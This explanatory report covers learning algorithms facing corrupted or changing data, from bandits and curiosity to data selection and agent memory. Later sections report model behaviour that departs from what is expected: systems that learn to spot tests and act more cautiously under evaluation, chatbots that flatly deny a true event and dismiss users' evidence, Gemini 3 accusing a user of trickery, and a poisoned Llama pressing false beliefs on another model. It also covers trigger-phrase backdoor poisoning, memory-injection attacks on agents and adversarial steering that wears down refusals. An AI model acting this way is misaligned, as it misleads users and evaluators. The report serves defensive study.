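The division corrects for how rarely the learner sees some options. A loss from an option chosen with 10% probability is multiplied by ten, which makes the totals right on average.

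If an option is worse than the best one by Δ per round, its total loss after t rounds is about Δt higher, and its probability falls to about 1 / (Δ²t). Each pick adds Δ to the regret, so the expected regret in round t is about 1 / (Δt), and summing over all T rounds gives about log T / Δ. If an adversary prevents any such gap, the probabilities stay spread out, and the regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1. The same rule therefore gives the best rate in both rows, and it does not depend on what kind of payoffs the learner faces.

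In simulations with random payoffs, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian method, and much better than UCB1. When the overall level of payoffs shifted but the gaps between options stayed the same, regret grew almost linearly for UCB1 and Thompson sampling but logarithmically for Tsallis-INF. The proof for random payoffs requires a unique best option, though the experiments suggest this condition is unnecessary. The proof also bounds only pseudo-regret, which compares expected totals, so lucky runs can offset disastrous ones. For a stricter measure, Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that no algorithm can be optimal in both settings.

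### A limited amount of corruption

The ad platform's payoffs fall between purely random and fully adversarial, because most clicks are genuine and bots distort some. Lykouris and colleagues started from an algorithm that tries all the options in turn and eliminates each one once it looks clearly inferior. An attacker who corrupts on the order of log T early rounds can make the algorithm permanently eliminate the best option.

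If the learner knows C, it can require a larger margin before eliminating an option, but then it takes longer to eliminate bad options even when there is no corruption. Lykouris and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm, called layers, and choose one at random in each round. The first layer gets most of the rounds, and each later layer gets half as many as the one before. A layer that runs in one round out of 256 also receives only about 1/256 of the corruption. If C is 240, that is less than one unit, too little to mislead the layer. When a slower layer eliminates an option, all the faster layers drop it too. The learner doesn't need to know C, because some layer will be slow enough to withstand whatever the attacker does. However, in 1,000 rounds, the layer that withstands a corruption of 240 would run only about four times, far too few to compare the options.

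In this algorithm's regret bound, C is multiplied by the number of options and divided by the gap. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) presented an improved algorithm that also needs no knowledge of C. According to *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026), work from 2019 reduced the contribution of corruption to an added term of KC. Tsallis-INF does better, although it was not specially adapted to handle corruption. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) lists the Tsallis-INF bound as the one in the table, in which C is only added.

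No algorithm can avoid the added C when regret is measured in true payoffs. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two options whose payoffs differ by 1. The attacker makes the options look identical for the first C rounds, so the learner can only guess and loses C/2 on average.

### An unknown number of changes

*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a method for handling changing payoffs that adds a schedule of restarts to an existing algorithm for stable conditions, such as UCB1. The main difficulty is that a learner rarely tries the options it has rejected, so it may take a long time to notice that one of them has become excellent, though it soon notices when the option it usually chooses gets worse.

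MASTER therefore starts fresh copies of the algorithm at random times and lets them run for 1, 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. The copy with the shortest scheduled run makes the decisions while the others pause. Because a fresh copy has no record of earlier payoffs, it tries the rejected options again. Each copy also supplies an optimistic estimate, which in a stable world is at least as high as the best option's average. MASTER restarts everything if one of two tests fails:

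- A copy earned clearly more than the lowest estimate so far, which means that some option has improved.
- The payoffs fell clearly below the estimates on average, which means that the learner's choices have got worse.

This gives a dynamic regret of about √(LT) for a fixed number of options, even when L is unknown. Auer and others had achieved the same for ordinary bandits in 2019, and MASTER extended it to many other learning problems. Like the change-point detectors for the cannonball game, MASTER treats every lasting discrepancy as a change. The thresholds in the proof are also so high that in a run of 1,000 rounds they exceed 1, the largest possible payoff, and neither test could ever fail. A practical version would need lower thresholds, and the proof would not apply to them.

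Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, study learners that don't know whether to expect a stable world or a changing one. They note that the two can be impossible to tell apart, because a burst of corruption looks like one change when it begins and another when it ends. A stable world with a few bursts looks exactly like a world with about two changes per burst. They therefore looked for an algorithm with the best possible static and dynamic regret at once.

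The difficulty is deciding how often to retry rejected options. Frequent retries catch changes early but are wasted if nothing changes. Qian and Wei found that the gains from retrying can offset the losses, because a learner that discovers a newly good option can earn more than the best single option would have. Their algorithm achieves both rates if the payoffs contain no noise, the learner knows the number of changes, and the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it fixes all the payoffs in advance. An adaptive adversary, which reacts to the learner's choices, can withdraw the improvement as soon as the learner finds it. Qian and Wei prove that no algorithm can achieve both rates against an adaptive adversary.

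Zhang (2026), in *Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary*, removed the first two conditions. Regret is measured against the best sequence of options that switches at most S times, and Zhang's algorithm comes within logarithmic factors of the optimal regret for every S at once. Its main learner starts with a low learning rate. In about half of the rounds, chosen at random, the algorithm tests whether shifting towards another option would have improved its results over periods of various lengths. When the accumulated improvement passes a threshold, the main learner restarts with its learning rate doubled.

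This settles a question open since 2019, but it is of theoretical interest for now because the bound includes the fourth power of log T. Even with two options, no switches and a constant factor of 1, the bound exceeds the number of rounds unless there are more than about 600 billion rounds. The result also doesn't cover a competitor who watches which ads the platform shows, because that competitor is an adaptive adversary.

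### The same record with two explanations

Suppose a learner chooses between two options in each of 1,000 rounds. Option A gives an average reward of 0.8 and option B gives 0.5. After round 600, A's average reward appears to drop to 0.2. Either A has changed, or someone is corrupting the readings and A still gives 0.8.

| Policy | Total if A has changed | Total if the readings are corrupted |
|---|---|---|
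| Stay with A | 560 | 800 |
| Switch to B after round 600 | 680 | 680 |

Switching at once gains 120 in the first case and loses 120 in the second. The learner sees the same numbers in both cases, whichever option it picks, so no algorithm can respond differently to the two. In each of the last 400 rounds, picking A loses 0.3 if A has changed and picking B loses 0.3 if it hasn't, so the learner's losses in the two cases always add up to 120. A learner that picks at random loses 60 either way, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

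Tsallis-INF would mostly stay with A. If its estimated totals were exact, its chance of picking B would be about 1% at round 600 and 11% at round 1,000, though chance errors in the estimates make individual runs vary. It stays even if A has really changed, because its benchmark is the best single option over the whole run. A's total of 560 still exceeds the 500 that B would have earned, and A would stay ahead until round 1,200. A version of MASTER with practical thresholds would restart and move to B, because its benchmark is the best option in each round. Neither algorithm identifies what happened to A, and they respond differently because their designers chose different benchmarks.

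Both responses are consistent with the bounds. If the drop is corruption, C is 400 × 0.6 = 240, so the bound for corrupted payoffs allows a loss of about 263. Picking B in every round from the start would lose only 300.

### Observed or uncorrupted payoffs

Anyone proving a regret bound has to define which payoffs count. Lykouris and colleagues mainly count payoffs after corruption, but they say the corruption should not count in applications such as spam. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) defines regret by the options' true averages. Zimmert and Seldin count payoffs after corruption, and by that measure the regret of Tsallis-INF grows only with the square root of C.

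The 2025 framework paper notes that the two measures can differ by an amount of order C. This difference is harmless when C is small, but in the example with A and B, the right choice depends on which measure is used. These algorithms hedge over how the data arise, but they can't hedge over which payoffs matter, because the analyst already decided that when defining regret.

The right definition depends on the application. Lykouris and colleagues also class as non-malicious corruption the case of a restaurant that becomes less attractive during construction next door. But customers who eat there during the construction really do have a worse meal, so a recommendation system should count their experience and temporarily send people elsewhere. If a competitor had written fake reviews instead, the meals would be as good as ever, and the system should ignore the drop in ratings.

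A better algorithm can cover both definitions if the corruption is limited. Suppose the analyst knows that nobody can corrupt more than 20 rounds. The learner then stays with A for 20 rounds after the drop and switches to B if the low readings continue. It loses nothing if the readings were corrupted and only 6 if A has changed. The limit of 20 rounds replaces a diagnosis, but it has to come from knowledge about the attacker. Without such a limit, the guaranteed loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. With ten times as many rounds before and after the drop, it would be 600 instead of 60.

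### Paying to see the true payoff

A different kind of feedback can reduce this loss. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) considers a learner that can spend resources to see the uncorrupted payoff of the option it just picked. Without some additional help of this kind, no algorithm withstands an attacker who can corrupt payoffs without limit. Verifying every round would make the attack pointless, but it would usually take too many resources.

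In the example, a few checks are enough to tell corruption from change. Suppose each payoff is either 1 or 0, such as a click or no click, and A's true payoff is 1 in 80% of rounds if the readings are corrupted and in 20% if A has changed. The learner verifies the payoffs from nine picks of A after the drop and stays with A if at least five were truly 1. This rule gives the right answer about 98% of the time in either case. If corruption and change are equally likely beforehand, the nine checks are worthwhile as long as each one lowers the learner's total payoff by less than about 6, which is 20 times the loss from one wrong pick.

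The checks have to use an independent channel. An ad platform that checks whether real people made the searches behind nine page views can't rely on browser data that the bots can fake. The result holds only for the period in which the platform made the checks, so it has to check again if A's clicks recover or fall again.

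## Which surprising events a system should learn or remember

Some programs choose where to look, what to study or what to store to improve their predictions. Many use surprise as a guide, because a model learns little from an observation it already predicts well. But a model also fails to predict pure noise and planted lies, so a program that learns from every surprising observation will learn those too.

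### The random screen

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If rewards are rare, the agent may never find one, so designers can add an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates for itself. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) used prediction error as the intrinsic reward. A neural network predicted a compressed version of what the agent would see next, and the agent received the squared error as its reward. As the network learned to predict a place, the error there fell, so the agent received less reward for staying.

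One test was a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found it, while agents with curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent can't predict the next channel, so its prediction error never fades, and it can collect curiosity reward indefinitely by switching channels. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

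Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and usually describe it as an agent that can't leave the screen. Burda and colleagues measured how often their agents reached the goal, but not how long they watched the screen. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) measured where agents went in a simpler world, a 30 × 30 grid whose cells each displayed 200 black or white pixels. In the learnable half of the grid, each cell always displayed the same picture, while in the other half every visit produced a new random picture. Agents rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand of 35,000 steps.

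Burda and colleagues point out that the problem can arise without true randomness, because a poor model or missing information can make an orderly world look as unpredictable as a random one. They did not see the problem in the video games they tested. Outside a game, however, someone could deliberately build a random screen to waste a robot's time.

### Rewarding progress instead of error

In 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a system for its prediction errors, and in the same year he proposed the first fix for the problem that noise keeps producing such errors. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the fix treated prediction errors as interesting only if they shrink over time. A new picture then produces reward until the model has learned it, and static should produce none.

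Progress is harder to measure than error. The simplest measure compares the error on an observation before and after the model trains on it. Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 at random, the model predicts 0.5, and each training step moves the prediction 10% of the way to the observed value. Whichever value appears, the error on it falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The agent gets a reward of 0.05, although the next value is as unpredictable as before. A pixel that never changes gives the same reward at first, but that reward shrinks as the model learns it, so the random pixel eventually gives a larger reward.

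Bhaskara and Wang tested this one-step measure in their grid, and it did worse than moving at random. They blame its reliance on a single noisy observation. In their own method, a second network called a critic estimates the noise floor, which is the error that would remain after the model had learned all it could. The reward is the current error minus this floor. In the random half, the best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the floor is √(200 × 0.25), or about 7.07. The critic's estimate was within 5% of that after 400 steps, long before the model had learned the pictures, because the critic only had to learn how hard each cell was to predict.

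| Basis of the reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| How rarely the agent has visited the cell | 5.59 |
| One-step progress | 2.94 |
| No reward, random moves | 2.35 |
| Error minus the learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise floor | 1.74 |

A model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel would also have an error of 7.07 on the learnable half, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing useful there. The figures are averages over five runs in one small artificial world. That world has no obstacles, which helps an agent that moves at random.

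In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) use a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would have made in the same situation. The reward is this expected error minus the current version's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. Static brings no reward on average, because both versions make equally large errors on it.

They tested this method on a simulated car that could choose to replace its true observation with random numbers. With this option, the share of positions and speeds that the car explored fell from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%, compared with drops of 33% to 86% for six rival methods. But four of the six had explored more than the new method when there was no noise, and the best of them reached 61% with noise. Since the new method's results varied by about 15 points between runs, its lead over that rival is uncertain.

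Learning to ignore noise can also make an agent miss a regime change. Suppose a cell in Bhaskara and Wang's grid stops showing static and starts showing a fixed picture. The model still predicts 0.5 for each pixel, so the error is 7.07, the critic's estimate of the floor is 7.07 and the reward is zero. If the critic had set the floor too low, the extra reward would have drawn the agent back until the critic corrected it. An estimate that is too high keeps the agent away from the evidence that would correct it. Bandit learners have the same problem with options they have rejected, and in both cases the learner has to retry some unrewarding options from time to time.

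### Reducible holdout loss

A developer can choose which examples a program trains on. Web data often contain more examples than a training run can use, and many of them have wrong labels. The loss on an example is normally the Shannon surprise of its label, so choosing the examples with the highest loss favours wrong labels, just as rewarding an agent for prediction error favours static.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, score each example by its reducible holdout loss:

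score = loss of the current model − loss of a reference model trained on held-out data.

The developer sets aside some examples from the same source as held-out data, trains a small reference model on them, and records that model's loss on every training example once. This loss estimates how surprising the example would remain to a model that had learned what can be learned from the source. At each training step, the program draws a large random batch, scores each example and trains on the top-scoring tenth.

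Ideally, the program would pick the example that most improves its predictions of the held-out data, but finding it would mean training on every candidate. The formula avoids this by using Bayes' rule, which shows that an example helps predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help predict the example. The second quantity is much easier to estimate. The practical version is a rough approximation. In one test, its ranking of examples had a correlation of 0.51 with that of the most faithful version the researchers could run.

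If an untrained model gives each of ten possible labels a probability of 10%, its loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A reference model that gives the right label a probability of 67% has a loss of about 0.4.

| Example | Current loss | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Learnable lesson | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| The same lesson once learned | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| True example from a new regime, held-out data from before the change | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
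| The same example, held-out data from after the change | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Planted example, held-out data with similar planted examples | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The method works as intended in the first three rows. The fourth violates its assumption that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the training data. The old reference model can't predict the new regime, so the score is the same as for a random label, and it can be lower if the old regime had a different answer. For example, if the reference model gives the new correct label a probability of 1%, its loss is 4.6 and the score is −2.3. A developer who used 2019 hospital records as held-out data could therefore have excluded the COVID-19 patients that a sepsis model most needed to learn from.

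Newer held-out data solve this problem, but an attacker may get planted examples into them too. The reference model then learns the attacker's pattern, and the program gives that pattern priority. As with the clean reference files for malware detectors, the developer needs a small, recent held-out set whose origin someone has checked.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on small photographs sorted into ten classes, after randomly changing 10% of the labels. It reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for training in random order and 28% for training on the examples with the highest loss. On a million clothing photographs from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random order.

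Training in fewer steps does not necessarily take less computing, because the program also has to score many examples that it then discards. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) compared the method with ordinary training on BERT, a language model, giving each the same computing time. After 24 hours, the method scored 77.8 on a set of language tests and ordinary training scored 78.3. The method did not improve validation loss on any of three text collections. None of these collections had deliberately corrupted labels, so the results cast more doubt on the method's promised speed than on its ability to filter out noise.

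The method also gives less weight to unusual inputs, because learning them does little for the average held-out example. Mindermann and colleagues warn that this could harm predictions about minority groups. For the same reason, the method could give too little weight to a rare but dangerous machine fault, so a developer who cares about rare events has to include enough of them in the held-out data.

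### Learning a new regime without losing the old one

*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same score when a language model is trained on a new domain, such as legal texts or German. The model can forget what it learned before, so developers mix in some of the original training data, a practice called replay, but they have to guess how much to use.

Thede and colleagues use two reference models:

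- For a new text, the reference is a copy of the model that has already trained on the new domain. The score measures how much the current model still has to learn.
- For an old text, the reference is the original model. The score is zero at the start and rises if the current model forgets the text.

The highest-scoring texts fill each training batch, whether they are new or old. In the legal test, the model learned the legal texts as well as it did when replayed old texts made up a fixed 10% of the data, but its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. In the German test, the share of replayed texts settled at 24% without anyone choosing it.

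This solves the problem in the fourth row of the table, because the reference model for new texts was trained on text from the new regime. However, somebody must first decide that the new texts are worth learning and then train a complete reference model on them. The method therefore relies on a diagnosis that has already been made. If the new texts came from an attacker, the reference model would learn from them just as well.

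The score for old texts doesn't distinguish forgetting from justified correction. If a museum has shortened its hours, a model that learns the new closing time will predict older pages about the museum less well. The method could then select those pages and teach the model the old time again. Putting a date on each page would help, as it did for the beliefs in Katsuno and Mendelzon's work.

*Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a simpler compromise. After a change, early updates still partly follow the old training objective, which is gradually phased out. This made learning more stable in tests ranging from image recognition to language models, but phasing out the old objective too slowly kept the learner relying on outdated data.

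### Memory that stores surprises

Some language models have a memory that learns while they read. The best-known design is *Titans* (2025), by Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni at Google. Its long-term memory is a small neural network whose weights change as text comes in:

1. For each token (a word or part of one), the model calculates a key and a value, which are a cue and the content to recall when that cue appears.
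2. The memory tries to produce the value from the key.
3. The program calculates the gradient of the squared error, which gives the direction and size of the change that each weight needs. A large gradient counts as a large surprise.
4. It updates the memory with two formulas:

S(now) = η × S(before) − θ × gradient

M(now) = (1 − α) × M(before) + S(now)

M is the memory's weights, and S is the current change to them. θ sets how strongly a new surprise counts, η how much of the previous change carries over, and α how fast the memory forgets. The model sets all three for each token, using rules it learned in training.

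Suppose the memory is a single weight that returns 0 for some cue, and a sentence gives the answer as 10. The gradient of the squared error is −20, so with a learning rate θ of 0.1 the weight moves to 2. If the momentum factor η is 0.5, the next tokens add another 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, even if they are unrelated to the cue. Without forgetting, the weight approaches 4. Momentum is meant to keep the memory learning after a surprising moment, because the words that follow may matter even if none of them is surprising. With a forgetting rate α of 1% per token, about 37% of what the memory holds would remain after 100 more tokens.

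The formulas subtract no noise floor or reference loss, so a misprint, a lie and a genuine correction can all have the same effect. Training the whole model provides some protection, because the model can learn to set θ low for kinds of text that seldom help predict later text. Random characters may be easy to recognize this way, but a well-written false statement is not, because it looks like the informative text that the model has learned to store.

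*It's All Connected* (2025), a follow-up from the Google group, presents a variant called Yaad that reacts less to outliers. It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only in proportion to the error once the error is large. This caps the gradient, much like the cap on each reading in the CUSUM alarm. One extreme token then has a limited effect, but a false statement repeated in a document can still shift the memory step by step. The published tests of these designs mainly measure language modelling and recall from long texts, not resistance to misleading texts.

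### How many planted documents are enough

The attacker's task is easier if he can reach the data from which a language model learns permanently. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included planted documents. Each of these contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish whenever its prompt contained the trigger.

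About 250 planted documents were enough for every model size, while 100 did not work reliably. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so its planted share was more than 20 times smaller, at about 0.00016% of the training text.

Additional clean text probably gave little protection because it never contained the trigger, so it never contradicted what the poisoned text taught. An attacker who wants to change a model's answer to a common question has to compete with all the correct documents about it. The experiment tested only a harmless, easily measured behaviour, and it doesn't establish that the number stays the same for larger models or more complicated behaviour. It does show that a developer can't assume a tiny share of bad data is safe.

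### How firmly models hold implanted facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested planted statements that do contradict what a model has learned. They used 24 false facts and implanted them one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. For each one, another language model wrote tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

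One implanted false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers checked whether Llama used this figure in a program for a smart oven, in safety advice for a commercial kitchen and in a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. In such indirect tasks, Llama generally applied the implanted facts, except for the most absurd ones.

They then tried to talk the model out of its false beliefs. They told it that its recent training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, which lowered belief only slightly. They also had a second model point out contradictions over four turns of debate. Llama mostly kept its false beliefs and often tried to persuade the other model of them. When the researchers had put a false fact in the model's instructions instead of training it in, the model often gave up the belief under this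 pressure.

Plausibility made a large difference. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law, were fragile and left distinct traces in the model's internal activity. The model trained on the gravity claim used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Nothing in the training data contradicted false statements about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which those data contain little or nothing.

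The researchers controlled the training, and half of all the documents in it supported the false fact. These conditions were much more favourable than an outside attacker could expect, so the result is weak evidence about what someone could achieve by posting pages on the web. It is better evidence about repairing a model that has absorbed a plausible falsehood. Such a model is poor at checking the falsehood because it reasons with the same weights that contain it, so an independent channel for checking has to come from outside the model.

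Counting agreeing sources can also mislead. The 40,000 documents had different styles and supposed authors, but all came from one description of a fictional world. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety in style and supposed author was a key reason the beliefs carried over to new tasks. A training program that treats each document as separate evidence will greatly overestimate the support for the claim.

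### Poisoned agent memory

Many AI agents keep notes in an external store, such as a database or a folder of text files, and look them up in later sessions. An attacker who can influence the notes doesn't need access to the training data.

Attackers usually reach an agent's memory through prompt injection, where text the agent reads as data, such as a web page or an email, contains instructions that it then follows. If the agent has no memory, the effect generally ends with the session. If it saves the instruction or a false claim as a note, the note can affect later tasks, when the attacker is no longer present and the note looks like the agent's own experience.

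If several users share an agent's memory, an attacker may not need a web page. Dong and colleagues (2025) showed in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* that an ordinary user could get misleading records into the memory just by asking the agent questions. When another user later asked about a related subject, the agent retrieved those records and reasoned from them.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) found that memory poisoning was much less effective when the memory already held many legitimate records, which competed with the false ones for retrieval. The paper also tested filters that score how trustworthy each record is. A strict threshold could block nearly every new record, while a lenient one let subtle attacks through. A filter that judges only a record's text has the same limit as a malware detector that examines only the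 files.

### Delay, provenance and rollback

A system can use new information before learning it permanently. For example, an agent might keep a new note in a temporary store, cite it when relevant and move it to long-term memory only after a waiting period. Suppose checks expose 10% of the remaining false notes each day. About 48% of the original false notes would remain after a week, and about 4% after 30 days. If nobody checks the notes, the waiting period only delays the move of true notes to long-term memory.

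The right delay therefore depends on how quickly errors are likely to be discovered and how much harm outdated information can do. A new telephone number may need only a call to confirm it. If a claim would change how the agent handles payments, the agent should wait for an independent channel to confirm it, however often the same source repeats it. In the meantime, the agent can act on an unconfirmed note if the action is easy to reverse.

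Provenance tags make it possible to apply such rules. A tag should record who supplied a note, when, and whether the agent observed the fact or read it. It should also list the earlier notes from which the agent derived this one. Suppose an agent saves a false claim from a web page on Monday, summarizes it on Tuesday and writes a plan based on the summary on Wednesday. Deleting Monday's note leaves the summary and the plan in place, but the operator can find both if the tags list every source. The agent must not be able to edit the tags, or an injected instruction could make it relabel a web page as an order from the owner.

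Undoing a mistake is much harder when the information is in a model's weights than when it is in a document store. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares the two cases. An operator can delete a harmful document from the store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a learned pattern from the weights. The operator can restore an earlier version of the weights, but this also erases everything legitimate the model has learned since. To recover that, the operator needs a log of the training data and enough computing power to retrain without the bad items.

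An adaptive memory like the one in Titans has the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it mixes everything it has read in one set of weights. Resetting it to remove a false entry also removes all the true ones. An external store with tags is therefore safer for facts that change often or come from untrusted sources. Slow changes to the weights suit skills and well-confirmed knowledge.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

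Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that when a system learns in use, developers can't assume, as they usually do, that test results from before release still apply. They distinguish learning within a session, in an external store and in the weights. At all three levels, a system's answer depends on its past experience as well as the question, so two copies of the same product can come to behave differently.

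A system can learn the wrong lesson from accurate data and well-meaning users. Oxford AIGI gives the hypothetical example of a programming assistant that refuses some requests for security reasons. Most of the users who object are professionals with a legitimate need, so the assistant learns to treat an objection as a sign of a legitimate user and gradually refuses less. An attacker could teach it the same lesson with a series of harmless-looking requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the first case benign drift and the second adversarial steering, and they note that both can lead to the same undesirable behaviour. Tests of the final behaviour would reveal the damage in either case, but the operator would need the update log to find out who caused it.

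Oxford AIGI suggests limiting how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and re-evaluating it when it exceeds that limit. The operator has to compare each update with the tested version. If each night's update may change up to 1% of the answers on a fixed test, and the operator compares it only with the night before, up to 30% of the answers could be different after a month without any warning. An attacker can exploit the same weakness to move an alarm's baseline in small steps. Oxford AIGI also proposes separating the parts that keep a system safe from the parts that learn, though it says none of these proposals is fully developed.

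Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test every copy after every update. They propose putting copies of the system through many simulated histories before release, some with ordinary users and some with attackers, to see what it could become. After release, a monitor would use the results to forecast how each copy will change. If developers calibrate the monitor on the released version, it may go out of date, raising alarms about things the system has since learned to handle and missing new failures.

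If a system learns from its tests, frequent testing could teach it to recognize them and behave more cautiously during a test than in normal use. Operators can reduce this risk by testing a copy and then discarding it, so that the version in service never trains on the test questions.

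## News reports: a hoax believed and a true event denied

A program that acts on the news has to judge reports of events it can't observe. If it accepts a hoax, it mistakes an attack for a change in the world, and if it rejects a true report, it makes the reverse mistake. In April 2013, traders and their programs sold shares after a false report of explosions at the White House. In January 2026, ChatGPT denied that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Both claims would have seemed very improbable the day before, so a surprise score could not have distinguished the hoax from the true report.

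### The Associated Press hoax

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, they posted: "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured." The account had nearly 2 million followers, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The timeline below combines details from Fortune (2013), Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones* and Associated Press (2013).

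| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:07:50 p.m. | Hackers post the false tweet |
| About 1:08:05 | The first high-frequency trading firms react |
| About 1:10 | The Dow Jones share index reaches 14,554, down 143 points (1%) from 14,697 |
| 1:12 | AP announces that its account has been hacked and the report is false |
| 1:18 | The Dow has recovered all its losses |

Reuters estimated that the S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value. Oil prices fell too, and investors moved money into US government bonds. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, but Press Herald noted that nobody had corroborated this.

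Automated trading got much of the blame. Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf* cites a Wall Street Journal report that programs scanning news feeds treated the tweet as true. Such programs existed. Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters sold news in a form that let a program score words as good or bad, and one software supplier had let trading firms feed tweets into their programs since 2009.

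However, Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex told Fortune that people probably made the first trades. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, and most respond only to specific news, such as the monthly jobs figures. Fifteen seconds is a long delay for a program but not for a person reading a tweet. Hunsader said that programs that follow the market then joined the selling, and that 20% of the trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Joe Saluzzi of the brokerage Themis Trading told Shine that programs may have sold in response to the tweet itself.

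Gambini (2015), in *With One False Tweet, Computer-Based Hack Crash Led to Real Panic*, writes that the speed of the fall led people to attribute the crash to algorithms. The speed doesn't show whether those algorithms were reading tweets or following prices, because a program that follows prices can sell as fast as one that reads tweets. A program that sells because of what a tweet says relies too heavily on one account, while a program that sells because prices are falling treats other sellers' reactions as new evidence, even if all of them are reacting to the same tweet.

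### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

American forces reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern time on 3 January 2026 and were back over water at 3:29, according to Fortune (2026). At 8:35 that morning, the AP reported that the United States had struck Venezuela and announced the capture of its president (Garcia Cano and Toropin, 2026).

Hours after the raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Perplexity, an AI search engine, said that no credible reporting supported the premise and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. The AI critic Gary Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's model did not make this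 mistake.

Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports similar trouble in Spain, where ChatGPT denied the attack for most of the day and dismissed users' screenshots of news stories as fakes or rumours.

Later tests gave mixed results. A couple of hours after Wired's questions, Marcus found that OpenAI had apparently fixed the problem in ChatGPT. On 5 January, the Tow Center gave ChatGPT Wired's prompt, and it searched the web and answered correctly. But in a comparison that Republic World (2026) updated the same day, ChatGPT still rejected the premise, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT's answers could vary like this if it searched the web for some prompts but not others.

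Some of the evidence for the true event was fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that some viral pictures of Maduro under armed guard contained the watermark of Google's AI tools. PolitiFact found the same watermark in another image. A fact-checker who exposes such a picture should stop counting it as evidence for the capture but not count it as evidence against the capture, because people also forge pictures of real events.

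### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 the day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. They also repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Once the model could search the web, its replies accepted the date and apologized. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar arguments with language models, including some about who held political office.

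A blog post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, quotes summaries of the model's reasoning while it edited a newsletter about recent AI news. Google's instructions to the model gave the date as 18 November 2025, but in its reasoning the model treated that date as part of an imagined future and the newsletter as fiction.

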